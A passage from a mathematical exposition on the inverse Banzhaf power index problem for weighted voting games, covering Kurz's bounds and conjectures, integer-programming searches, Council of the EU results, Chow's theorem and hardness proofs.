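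The game [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1] illustrates the rounding with a single major voter. In the slice without the strongest voter, all 16 coalitions lose. In the slice with the strongest voter, 15 coalitions win and only the one containing that voter alone loses. The four edges from that losing coalition within the slice are the minor voters' four swings. Rounding makes the lone coalition win, so the strongest voter becomes a dictator with 16 swings instead of 15. The distance from the original shares, 15/19 and four times 1/19, to dictatorship is 8/19, or 0.42. With ε = 4/19, the original theorem gives a bound of 1.30 and Kurz's version gives 0.84, so both bounds are loose when ε is this large.

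### A lower bound for (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0)

The closest two-voter games are at distance 1/2 from (3/4, 1/4). To see whether minor voters can reduce this distance, we fix ε and consider how much power a game gives them.

If the minor voters have a total share of at least ε, they have at least ε too much, since their target is zero. The two major voters must then have at least ε too little between them, so the distance is at least 2ε. If the minor voters have less than ε, the theorem puts the game close to a two-voter distribution, and every two-voter distribution is at least 1/2 from the target. By the triangle inequality, the distance is then at least

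$$\frac12-\left(\frac{5\varepsilon}{1-3\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\right).$$

With ε = 0.01, the first case guarantees a distance of only 0.02. A larger ε improves the first bound and weakens the second, and the two are equal at ε = 1/18, where the first is 2ε = 1/9 and the second is 1/2 − (1/3 + 1/18) = 1/9. So every simple game, with any number of voters, is at least 1/9 from the target. Kurz derived this bound in the 2012 paper on the inverse problem, and Kurz and Napel point out that it is the best the original theorem can give.

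With the tighter version, the two bounds are 2ε and 1/2 − 6ε. They are equal when ε = 1/16, which raises the guaranteed distance to 1/8.

The same reasoning works for any target that gives all the power to k voters. If the closest game among those k voters alone is at distance Λ from the target, Kurz's version implies that adding voters can never reduce the distance below Λ/(k+2). For example, the shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 0.2 from the closest three-voter game. Adding voters with a target share of zero can't reduce that distance below 0.04, however many are added.

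A target can also be out of reach when the minor voters are meant to have some power. Kurz considers a target with 72.5% of the power for one voter, 22.5% for another and the remaining 5% spread equally over everyone else. The power distribution of every simple game differs from it by at least 3/80, or 0.0375.

### The closest games for up to sixteen voters

By these bounds, the distance is at least 1/8, but the smallest achievable distance could be larger. Kurz used integer programming to find the closest game to (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0), for up to 11 voters among all simple games and up to 16 among complete and weighted games. Wherever the results overlap, the smallest distance is the same in all three classes. The table lists a closest weighted game for each size. For even numbers of voters from four upwards, the smallest distance is the same as with one fewer voter, so the extra voter is a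 null voter.

| Voters | A closest weighted game | Distance | Second voter's share (target 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1; 1, 0] | 1/2 = 0.5000 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | [3; 2, 1, 1] | 2/5 = 0.4000 | 0.200 |
| 5, 6 | [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 15/38 ≈ 0.3947 | 0.053 |
| 7, 8 | [14; 11, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1] | 30/79 ≈ 0.3797 | 0.063 |
| 9, 10 | [33; 26, 7, 7, 7, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1] | 239/630 ≈ 0.3794 | 0.060 |
| 11, 12 | [80; 63, 17, 17, 17, 12, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1] | 478/1263 ≈ 0.3785 | 0.061 |
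| 13, 14 | [193; 152, 41, 41, 41, 29, 12, 12, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1] | 3823/10102 ≈ 0.3784 | 0.061 |
| 15, 16 | [466; 367, 99, 99, 99, 70, 29, 29, 12, 12, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1] | 7646/20207 ≈ 0.3784 | 0.061 |

The value Kurz printed for 15 and 16 voters, 0.3783563, seems to be a misprint. Counting the swings in the listed game gives 7646/20207, or 0.3783837.

Adding voters beyond three brings the distribution of power only slightly closer to the target, and a designer might not want the improvement because it can leave the second voter with much less power than intended. In the 15-voter game, the first voter has a veto and 75.0% of the power, almost exactly the target. The second voter, who should have 25%, gets 6.1%, the same as the third and fourth. The other eleven voters share 6.8%. The three-voter game [3; 2, 1, 1] has a slightly larger total distance from the target, at 0.4, but it gives the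 second voter 20%.

Kurz noticed that the best distances follow a simple rule. Let m be n/2, rounded up, and write the best distance as aₘ/bₘ. The sequence starts with 1/2 and 2/5. After that,

$$\frac{a_m}{b_m}=\frac{8a_{m-1}-1}{8b_{m-1}-2}\ \text{ for odd } m,\qquad \frac{a_m}{b_m}=\frac{2a_{m-1}}{2b_{m-1}+3}\ \text{ for even } m.$$

The fractions fall towards 14/37, or about 0.37838. Kurz conjectured that, for any n, no simple game with n voters comes closer to the target than the distance this formula gives. A second conjecture is that for three or more voters, every target has a weighted game within the same distance aₘ/bₘ, which would make (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0) the hardest target.

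From 33 onwards, each quota in the table is twice the previous quota plus the one before that, and the weights grow by the same rule. Continuing the pattern produces games whose distance from the target tends to 14/37, so designers can certainly get that close. It is not known whether some larger game gets closer.

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for either conjecture. The best bound proved for every number of voters is still 1/8, about a third of the conjectured limit. The computations support the first conjecture well for small bodies. For simple games in general, however, they stop at 11 voters, so they don't rule out a better game with 30.

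### Other power indices

The proof depends on a property of the Banzhaf index that holds in any slice where the minor voters affect the result: they have at least one swing for every coalition that rounding has to change. Kurz found the same property in several other indices, though with weaker constants. In the table, ε is again the minor voters' total share, and the bound is the largest possible distance between the original distribution and the rounded one.

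| Index | What it counts for a voter | Bound | Bound for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | swings | (2k+2)ε | 6ε |
| Public Good | minimal winning coalitions that include the voter | (5k²+10k+9)ε/4 | 12.25ε |
| Deegan–Packel | the same, with one point per coalition split equally | (5k²+14k+13)ε/4 | 15.25ε |
| Shift | winning coalitions that lose if a member leaves or gives way to a weaker voter | (k²+3k+2)ε | 12ε |
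| Shift–Deegan–Packel | the same, with one point per coalition split equally | (4k²+2k+2)ε | 22ε |

The last two indices apply only to complete games. For the Public Good index, the bound implies that the power distribution of every simple game is at least 0.07 from (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0).

The Johnston index gives one point to each winning coalition that would lose if some member left, and splits that point equally among the members whose departure would make it lose. Kurz proved that rounding slices can't give a similar theorem for this index, even with a different rule for which way to round.

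A simple case of Kurz's construction shows why. The first voter can pass any proposal alone, and the second can pass one with the support of a majority of an odd number of minor voters. When the second voter passes a proposal with exactly the minor votes needed, each of those minor voters is essential, and the Banzhaf index counts a separate swing for each. With 101 minor voters, these swings make up about two thirds of the total. The Johnston index instead divides a single point among the essential voters in each such coalition, so the minor voters together get about 4%. As their number grows, the Johnston shares tend to 3/4 for the first voter, 1/4 for the second and nothing for the rest. Games can therefore come arbitrarily close to this target under the Johnston index, but not under the Banzhaf index.

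Kurz also considered a family of indices in which the other voters vote yes with some probability p instead of 1/2. Rounding each slice to its majority fails for every p other than 1/2. Kurz conjectured that the rounding would work if a slice were made winning only when more than a fraction p of its coalitions win. The question doesn't apply to a few other indices, because power can't be concentrated under them. One of these counts the winning coalitions that contain a voter. Each voter belongs to at least half of all winning coalitions, so no voter can score more than twice as much as another.

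Kurz left the question open for the Shapley–Shubik index. In the 2012 computations, the closest game to (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0) under this index was exactly 1/3 away for every number of voters from 3 to 15, and for complete and weighted games with 16. Kurz conjectured that no game of any size comes closer.

### Regions with many representatives

Alon and Edelman also showed how to avoid this obstacle when voters belong to regions and the designer cares about each region's total power. If the regions are large enough, the designer can get as close as desired to any distribution of power among them.

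Suppose there are r regions with target shares b₁, …, bᵣ, and the designer will accept a total error of ε. Each region must contain more than r/ε voters. Let t be r/ε, rounded up. Region i gets tᵢ representatives, where tᵢ is tbᵢ rounded up or down so that the tᵢ add up to t. A proposal passes if at least half of the t representatives support it, and nobody else's vote counts.

All representatives have the same role, so each has a share of 1/t, and region i has tᵢ/t. This differs from bᵢ by less than 1/t, which is at most ε/r. Over r regions, the total error is at most ε. The proof uses the threshold of one half only because it treats the representatives alike, so a rule under which any single representative can pass a proposal would also work. Kurz notes that the construction works for any index whose shares are never negative, add up to 1, are equal for identical voters and are zero for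 null voters.

Four representatives are enough to reach the target (3/4, 1/4). If three come from the first region and one from the second, majority rule among the four gives the regions exactly 3/4 and 1/4 of the power.

However, the three representatives must be free to disagree. If they always vote together, the game again has only two voters, and the first region decides everything. The construction also measures a region's power by adding up its representatives' shares, which is not the same as the chance that the region as a whole decides the result. It could suit a parliament whose members follow their own judgement, but the theorem still applies to a council in which each government casts a single vote or instructs all its delegates.

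### Targets the theorem does not cover

Few real designers would ask for a power distribution like (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0), although Kurz and Napel imagine a firm in which a majority and a minority partner want to split control three to one and leave the other shareholders with none. More generally, they conclude that for some targets, methods that adjust weights until the error falls below a fixed level will never stop.

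Every game is at least 1/8 from (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0), so every target within 1/16 of that point is also at least 1/16 from every game. Such targets are extremely rare when there are many voters, because they leave at most 1/32 of the power to all voters except the two most powerful. Among ten-voter targets drawn uniformly at random, fewer than one in a billion meets even that condition.

The theorem often gives no information about the targets that councils of states usually choose. For example, among the six founders of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg would be the only minor voter. The 1958 rule already comes within about 0.11 of the square-root target for the other five members, which is too close for the theorem to give a lower bound above zero.

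Kurz suggests sorting targets by what happens as the number of voters grows. Kurz's "islands" are voters whose targets stay above a fixed level, and the "ocean" is made up of voters whose individual targets shrink towards zero. The theorem applies when the ocean's total share is close to zero. If there are no islands, results on large voting bodies show that weights equal to the target give nearly the right power under certain conditions.

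Targets are harder to assess when they combine a few large voters, the islands, with an ocean of tiny voters that should keep a substantial share of the power. When many tiny voters flip coins, their yes votes almost always add up to about half their combined weight. Kurz and Napel explain that the large voters then effectively play a game among themselves, with the quota reduced by half the ocean's weight. Giving the ocean a third of the weight therefore does not guarantee it anything close to a third of the power. Kurz reports a limit result for the Banzhaf index when all the ocean's voters have equal weights, but it fails when their weights differ.

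Alon and Edelman wrote that little was known about how the achievable distributions are spread over the space of targets, and they doubted that their technique could answer the question completely. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) still lists it as an open research question. Its evidence suggests that some regions near the boundary of the space, where at least one voter's target is close to zero, are out of reach for every simple game. No comparable theorem establishes which targets farther from the boundary become reachable as the number of voters grows.

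## Finding the best game exactly

Complete lists of games exist only for up to nine voters, and the impossibility theorem gives little information about the targets that councils usually choose. Kurz's 2012 paper introduced an exact method that finds the closest game without listing every game. The best distances for up to 16 voters in the previous section came from this method. It turns the inverse problem into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can then find a solution or prove that none exists.

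### One unknown for each coalition

For every coalition S, the program has an unknown x_S, which is 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses. Write N for the set of all voters. The unknowns describe a simple game exactly when

$$x_\emptyset=0,\qquad x_N=1,\qquad x_S\le x_{S\cup\{i\}}\ \text{ for every } S \text{ and every voter } i\notin S.$$

The last condition means that adding a supporter never turns a win into a loss. Comparing coalitions that differ by a single voter is enough, because any larger coalition can be built by adding voters one at a time. With ten voters this takes 5,120 inequalities, while comparing every coalition with every larger one that contains it would take 58,025.

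The difference x_{S∪{i}} − x_S is 1 if S is a swing for voter i and 0 otherwise, so voter i's number of swings is

$$\eta_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big(x_{S\cup\{i\}}-x_S\big).$$

With three voters A, B and C, six coalitions are left to decide, and the conditions are

$$x_A\le x_{AB},\quad x_A\le x_{AC},\quad x_B\le x_{AB},\quad x_B\le x_{BC},\quad x_C\le x_{AC},\quad x_C\le x_{BC}.$$

Exactly 18 choices of zeros and ones satisfy them, one for each labelled simple game. The swing counts are

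$$\begin{aligned}\eta_A&=1+x_A+x_{AB}+x_{AC}-x_B-x_C-x_{BC},\\ \eta_B&=1+x_B+x_{AB}+x_{BC}-x_A-x_C-x_{AC},\\ \eta_C&=1+x_C+x_{AC}+x_{BC}-x_A-x_B-x_{AB}.\end{aligned}$$

In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], AB and AC win and the other four coalitions lose. The formulas give 3, 1 and 1 swings, matching the count by hand.

### Turning the distance into a yes-or-no question

The normalised index divides a voter's swings by the total η = η₁ + … + ηₙ. Both numbers depend on the unknowns, so the ratio isn't linear and the program can't minimise the distance directly. Kurz instead fixes a number α and looks for any game within distance α of the target. Multiplying the distance condition by η removes the division:

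$$\delta_i\ge \eta_i-t_i\eta,\qquad \delta_i\ge t_i\eta-\eta_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i\le\alpha\,\eta.$$

Since the targets tᵢ and α are fixed numbers, all three conditions are linear. The first two make δᵢ at least as large as the gap between voter i's swings and tᵢ times the total number of swings. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] has five swings in all, so the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) corresponds to 2.5, 1.5 and 1 swings. The gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 1, so the last condition holds when α is at least 1/5.

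The distance is always between 0 and 2, and the search narrows this range by bisection. It first tries the midpoint, α = 1. If the solver finds a game, that game's distance becomes the new upper end of the range. If it proves that there is none, α becomes the new lower end. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the solver might first return majority rule, at distance 1/3. It then finds no game for α = 1/6, but for α = 1/4 it finds [3; 2, 1, 1] or its dual, at distance 0.2. After that every attempt fails, and the lower end rises towards 0.2.

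Kurz and Napel stop when the range is narrower than 1/(n2ⁿ)², because two different power distributions are always at least that far apart. With ten voters this takes at most 28 attempts. But two very different games can be almost equally far from a target, so the rule guarantees the best distance only to within that margin, which for ten voters is about 10⁻⁸ and too small to matter to a designer.

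For the Shapley–Shubik index, a single integer program can minimise the distance without bisection, because the index's values always add up to 1 and don't need to be divided by their total. Kurz and Napel note the irony that the Banzhaf index is easier to compute but has the harder inverse problem.

### Conditions for complete and weighted games

To restrict the search to complete games, Kurz numbers the voters from strongest to weakest and adds the condition that replacing a member with a weaker voter never turns a loss into a win. With three voters this puts the coalitions almost in a single line:

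$$0=x_\emptyset\le x_C\le x_B\le\{x_A,\;x_{BC}\}\le x_{AC}\le x_{AB}\le x_{ABC}=1.$$

Only A and BC have no fixed order. Eight assignments of zeros and ones fit this line, and they are the eight three-voter games, up to renaming the voters.

For weighted games, the weights and the quota become unknowns too. Every coalition S then needs two more conditions:

$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i\ \ge\ q-M(1-x_S),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}w_i\ \le\ q-1+M\,x_S.$$

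M is a constant larger than the total weight. If S wins, the first condition requires it to weigh at least q, and the second has no effect because M is so large. If S loses, the second requires it to weigh at most q − 1, and the first has no effect. Kurz takes M from a known upper bound on the weights needed for an n-voter game, 4n((n+1)/4)^((n+1)/2), which is about 10,400 for ten voters and 3.9 million for fifteen.

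Every weighted game is complete, so the completeness conditions are logically unnecessary here. Kurz found that adding them anyway drastically reduced the computing time.

### Why the solver is slow

Integer programming software starts by letting the unknowns take fractional values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the software picks an unknown with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch of the search and to 1 in another, and solves each branch the same way. The search is fast if the relaxed problems soon become unsolvable, because the software can then drop whole branches.

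For the inverse problem, Kurz reports that the lower bound on the distance stays at zero for a long time. It must start there because every target distribution has a perfect fractional solution, in which x_S is the sum of the targets of the voters in S. Adding voter i to any coalition then raises the value by tᵢ, so ηᵢ = 2ⁿ⁻¹tᵢ and the shares match the target. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this gives values such as x_A = 0.5 and x_AB = 0.8, with "swing counts" of 2, 1.2 and 0.8. In effect, this solution is the rule that picks a dictator at random, with x_S as the probability that the dictator belongs to S. The completeness and weight conditions don't exclude it. The software can rule out games only by fixing coalitions as winning or losing, and there are 2ⁿ coalitions.

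The next table gives Kurz's running times for the target (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0).

| Voters | Simple games | Complete games | Weighted games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 11 | 2.3 hours | 2.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 13 | | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 15 | | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 16 | | 6.8 days | 2.3 days |

With 11 voters, the search went through 311,199 subproblems for simple games but only 110 for complete games. The search is shorter for complete games because ranking the voters settles many coalitions in advance. With 16 voters, the search for complete games was slow because each of its 248 subproblems took about 40 minutes.

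Square-root targets are harder to solve exactly. Kurz and Napel used the commercial solver CPLEX 12.4 on a four-core AMD Opteron processor with 132 GB of memory. For complete games with 12 members, the solver took 18 minutes for the target (3/4, 1/4, 0, …, 0), but ran for five days on a square-root target without proving that its best game was optimal. This is probably because many games come close to a square-root target, so the solver has to fix far more coalitions as winning or losing before it can rule out a better game. For simple games with nine members, Kurz and Napel gave up on the square-root target after 18 million subproblems.

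These times are from around 2012, and newer machines and software would be faster, but each additional voter doubles the number of coalitions. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* puts the practical limit at about 15 voters. It poses the open problem of finding a method that could routinely handle 30 voters and bound how far its answer could be from the best.

### Branch and bound on partly built games

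Because the relaxed problem is so weak, Kurz also outlined a search that combines the integer program with the step-by-step construction used to list games. The search builds complete games one winning coalition at a time. It drops a partly built game if no weights fit the coalitions chosen so far, a test already used in listing games, or if every way of finishing the game would leave it further from the target than the best game already known.

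To check the second reason, the program fixes the coalitions already decided and solves the relaxed problem for the rest. Suppose three voters have the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the search has fixed BC as winning and B alone as losing. The ranking of the voters then settles everything except whether A wins alone. If x_A can take any value from 0 to 1, the swing counts are 2 + x_A, 2 − x_A and 2 − x_A. The smallest distance from the target is 0.1, at x_A = 2/3, so fixing these coalitions has raised the lower bound from 0 to 0.1. A search that already had a game closer than 0.1 could abandon this branch. The best three-voter game is at 0.2, so this search has to continue, and it finds that game when it sets x_A to 1.

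The search drops more branches if it starts with a good game, and Kurz suggests finding one with Leech's method of adjusting the weights. De Keijzer and colleagues point out that Kurz does not analyze the search's running time, whereas their own enumeration method has a proven upper bound on its running time.

### The best distances for the Council of the European Union

Kurz and Napel applied the integer program to square-root targets for the Council of the European Union and its predecessors, using population figures from each period. An asterisk marks the best distance found where they did not prove it optimal.

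| Year | Members | Simple games | Complete games | Weighted games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 0.0519 | 0.0519 | 0.0519 |
| 1973 | 9 | 0.0053* | 0.0086 | 0.0104 |
| 1981 | 10 | 0.0026* | 0.0048 | 0.0072 |
| 1986 | 12 | 0.0010* | 0.0010* | 0.0052* |
| 1995 | 15 | 0.0005* | 0.0005* | 0.0005* |
| 2006 | 25 | below 0.0000005* | below 0.0000005* | below 0.0000005* |
| 2011 | 27 | below 0.0000005* | below 0.0000005* | below 0.0000005* |

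For 15 or more members, the figures for simple and complete games are copied from the result for weighted games, since every weighted game is also complete and simple.

With six members, requiring weights does not increase the distance from the target. With nine, the best weighted game is 20% further from the target than the best complete game and about twice as far as the best simple game found. With ten, it is 49% further than the best complete game and 2.7 times as far as the best simple game found. The weighted results for nine and ten members are proved optimal, but better simple games may exist, so the true gap between weighted and simple games is at least this large. The fivefold difference for 12 members is less reliable because none of the three values is proved optimal.

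These are large ratios between small numbers. When Kurz and Napel measured the largest single deviation instead, the best weighted game for nine members missed any country's target by at most 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for complete games. Careful optimisation matters more than the choice of class, since using the target as the weights with a standard quota leaves the nine-member council at a distance of at least 0.06 from the target. With 25 or 27 members, no other class could improve on the weighted game by more than 0.0000005, even if that game is not optimal.

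The result for six members depends on the measure of distance. Kurz and Napel also tried a measure that multiplies each country's deviation by the square root of its share of the total population. This weighting is meant to count every citizen's gain or loss of influence equally. The number of citizens grows in proportion to a country's population, but each citizen's chance of being decisive at home falls with the square root of the population, so the product of the two grows with the square root. By this measure, the best simple game for the six founders has a distance of 0.0190, while the best complete and weighted games both have a distance of 0.0215.

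### What insisting on weights costs

Kurz argues in the 2020 study of weighted games that weights have a practical advantage because n weights and a quota are enough to describe a rule, whereas other rules may need a list of coalitions that grows exponentially with n. Weights are also familiar and easy to explain.

Complete games offer more power distributions than weighted games. Kurz counts 18,600 for seven voters, compared with 14,720 for weighted games, and 4,616,157 for eight, compared with 1,366,032. But the complete lists showed that none of the extra distributions is more than 0.060 from a weighted one. For nine to eleven voters, Kurz added null voters to the worst smaller games and used the integer program to find the closest weighted games, which showed that the worst-case distance is still at least 0.055. Complete games chosen at random were much easier to match, and for the nine-member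 council, restricting the search to weighted games increased the distance from the target by only 0.0017. Kurz concludes that complete games are probably not worth the trouble if only the power distribution matters.

One real test case is the Council's voting rule under the Treaty of Lisbon. As Kurz describes it, a proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states support it and they represent at least 65% of the population, or if all but at most three states support it. No single list of weights gives this rule, but Kurz found a weighted game whose power distribution is within 0.00001 of it. This comparison covers only the shares of power, and two rules with the same shares can still have different winning coalitions.

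Simple games that are not complete can have a larger advantage. Kurz and Napel considered a target in which every voter has the same power except the last, who has half as much. For six voters, the target shares are 2/11 for each of the first five and 1/11 for the sixth. The best weighted or complete game is 0.114 from this target. One such game is [4; 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1], which gives the first four voters 6/32 each and the last two 4/32 each.

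A simple game can meet this target exactly. Number the voters 1 to 6, and let a proposal pass if it has at least five supporters, or if its supporters are one of the groups 1234, 1235, 1246, 1345, 1356, 2345 and 2456. The first five voters then have 8 swings each and the sixth has 4. (Kurz and Napel's printed list leaves out 1234, and without it the counts are 7, 7, 7, 7, 9 and 5.) This game isn't complete, because replacing voter 1 with voter 2 in 1356 turns a win into a loss, and so does replacing voter 2 with voter 1 in 2456.

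A council seems unlikely to adopt this rule. Voters 1 to 5 have equal power, but the choice of which groups of four can pass a proposal looks arbitrary, and members would need the list to know whether a vote had passed. The extra 0.114 of accuracy might not justify such a rule.

Kurz and Napel found simple games that match this kind of target exactly for every number of voters from 6 to 18. They also constructed weighted games whose distance from the target shrinks roughly like 1/(2n), where n is the number of voters, so requiring weights causes less error in larger bodies. Kurz conjectures that no weighted game can get closer to the target than some constant divided by n.

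## Proof that the exact problem is computationally hard

All the exact methods so far take exponential time. The integer program has an unknown for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, and listing every game takes longer still. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires as its input grows, gives strong evidence that no exact method can solve the problem for every target in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

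### Computing the power in a given game

Even the forward problem, computing the Banzhaf indices from known weights and a known quota, is hard in general. Suppose we want to know how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to T. We can make each number a voter's weight, add one more voter with weight 1, and set the quota at T + 1. The extra voter has a swing exactly when the other yes voters' weights add up to T, so the number of swings this voter has equals the number of subsets we want to count. Luxembourg had the extra voter's role under the 1958 rule, with T equal to 11.

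Whether any subset adds up to T is a question in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions where a yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the subset is the proof. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the matching counting questions, such as how many subsets add up to T. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem.

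*NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* (Prasad and Kelly, 1990) proved that computing the absolute Banzhaf index is #P-complete. It also proved that deciding whether a voter has any swings is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. Comparing power is no easier. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) proved that deciding which of two consortia would give a company more power is complete for PP, or "probabilistic polynomial time", the class of questions about whether more than half of all candidate solutions pass an easily checked test.

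The hard cases have weights with many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the forward problem quickly. The computer builds a table of how many coalitions have each total weight below the quota q. It starts with the empty coalition, at weight 0, and adds the voters one at a time. A voter with weight w can join any coalition already in the table, forming a new one that weighs w more. To find voter i's swings, the computer removes i's contribution from the finished table and adds up the entries from q − wᵢ to q − 1. With n voters, earlier versions took time proportional to n²q, and Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced this to nq for all voters together. This is not polynomial time in the strict sense, because each extra digit in the quota makes the table ten times longer.

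Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, found a faster method. They write the table as a polynomial,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+x^{w_i}\big),$$

in which the coefficient of xʲ is the number of coalitions with total weight j. For the five members other than Luxembourg, the polynomial is (1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)². Its coefficient of x¹¹ is 0 and its coefficient of x¹⁰ is 6, which are Luxembourg's swings with quotas of 12 and 11.

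Their method first finds the coefficients below x^q with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of multiplying polynomials. It then replaces each coefficient with the running total. Dividing by 1 + x^{wᵢ} removes voter i, and the number of voter i's swings is then the difference between two running totals. Finding this number takes about q/wᵢ operations. Voters with equal weights have equal power, so the method does this calculation only once for each different weight. The total for these calculations is at most q/1 + q/2 + q/3 + …, which is about q log q. The whole method therefore takes time proportional to n + q log q. With 1,000 voters and a quota of a million, that is about 20 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

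Large weights are also manageable if there are few voters. Kakimura and Terai cite a method by Klinz and Woeginger that takes time proportional to n²2^{n/2} whatever the weights, or about 30 million steps for 30 voters. Computing the power distribution of a real council is therefore easy. The hard part of designing one is choosing among the possible games.

### Chow's theorem

The hardness proof depends on knowing when two games must be identical, given that each voter has the same power in one as in the other. C. K. Chow answered a version of this question in 1961 for linear threshold functions, which electrical engineers were then studying as circuit components.

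Write xᵢ = 1 if voter i votes yes and xᵢ = −1 for a no, and let f(x) be 1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails. A weighted voting game passes a proposal when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, so the yes weight minus the no weight must reach a threshold θ. If the weights add up to W, a quota of q corresponds to θ = 2q − W. A linear threshold function has the same form but also allows negative weights. If all votes are independent flips of a fair coin, the n + 1 Chow parameters are the averages

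$$\hat f(0)=\mathbf E[f(x)],\qquad \hat f(i)=\mathbf E[f(x)\,x_i]\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

The first coefficient is the fraction of coalitions that win minus the fraction that lose. In a voting game, f̂(i) is voter i's absolute Banzhaf index. We can show this by pairing each coalition without i with the same coalition plus i. The pair's two terms in the average that defines f̂(i) cancel unless adding i changes the result.

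Chow's theorem states that no other rule has the same Chow parameters as a linear threshold function. De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012), in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*, give the short proof. Let f be a linear threshold function and write ℓ(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ. We can shift θ very slightly, without changing f, so that ℓ(x) is never exactly zero. Let g be any rule with the same parameters. It may even decide some votes by lottery, in which case g(x) lies between −1 and 1. Then

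$$0=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(\hat f(i)-\hat g(i)\big)-\theta\big(\hat f(0)-\hat g(0)\big)=\mathbf E\big[\ell(x)\,(f(x)-g(x))\big]=\mathbf E\big[|\ell(x)|\cdot|f(x)-g(x)|\big].$$

The sum is zero because f and g have the same parameters. The last step holds because f(x) is 1 when ℓ(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative, so f(x) − g(x) never has the opposite sign to ℓ(x). An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. Since ℓ(x) is never zero, f and g agree everywhere.

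Chow's theorem applies only if at least one of the two rules is weighted. In the earlier committee, a proposal passes if both northerners or both southerners back it. A second rule pairs each northerner with a different southerner and passes a proposal if both members of either pair back it. The two rules differ, but both have seven winning coalitions and give every member three swings, so by the theorem neither is weighted.

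All n + 1 numbers are necessary, as the three-voter games show.

| Game | Winning coalitions | f̂(0) | Absolute indices | Normalised indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | 3 of 8 | −1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| [2; 2, 1, 1] | 5 of 8 | 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| [3; 1, 1, 1] | 1 of 8 | −3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| [2; 1, 1, 1] | 4 of 8 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
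| [1; 1, 1, 1] | 7 of 8 | 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The absolute indices alone can't distinguish a game from its dual, and the normalised shares can't distinguish majority rule from unanimity either.

De and colleagues use Chow's theorem to find the game, which Chow's proof doesn't show how to do. Their linear program has an unknown between −1 and 1 for each coalition and requires the n + 1 averages to match the given parameters. If a weighted game has these parameters, it is the program's only solution, and a second linear program finds its weights. The running time is exponential in n, which is still faster than the time exponential in n² needed to check every game.

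Kurz's integer program allows fractional solutions for every target, which slows the search. Fractional solutions can't occur here, because the input fixes the number of winning coalitions and each voter's absolute power as well as the power shares. However, a designer rarely has the exact Chow parameters of an actual game.

In 2012 De and colleagues still described the complexity of the exact problem as open. They pointed out that checking a proposed answer is #P-complete, since it involves counting winning coalitions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that finding an answer is also hard.

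### From equal partitions to the inverse problem

Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2019) proved that the exact problem is computationally hard in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games*. In their version, the input is a threshold θ and target indices c₁, …, cₙ. The task is to find non-negative weights that add up to 1 and give every voter exactly the target index, or to answer "NO" if there are none. A threshold of θ = 0 means that a proposal needs half the total weight.

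The proof is a chain of reductions that starts from a counting problem already known to be hard. Each reduction shows that a method for solving one problem would also solve the problem before it. The full proof covers a family of power indices, but it is simpler for the Banzhaf index.

The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to divide positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal totals. If xᵢ is 1 when aᵢ is in the first group and −1 when it is in the second, the totals are equal exactly when a·x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ is zero. Counting the choices of signs that make this sum zero is #P-complete. If a₁, …, aₙ are voters' weights, each such choice is a tied vote.

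Next, define K(a) as the average of |a·x| over all choices of signs. Anyone who could compute this average could also count the ties. Choose a number y between 0 and 1/2. Then

$$K(a_1-y,a_2,\dots,a_n)+K(a_1+y,a_2,\dots,a_n)-K(2a)=2y\cdot\Pr[a\cdot x=0].$$

To see why, fix the signs and let s = a·x. Lowering and raising a₁ by y turns |s| into |s − y| and |s + y|, in one order or the other. If s is not zero, |s| is at least 1 because the aᵢ are whole numbers, so the two values sum to 2|s|, and subtracting the third average cancels this. If s is zero, they sum to 2y and there is nothing to subtract.

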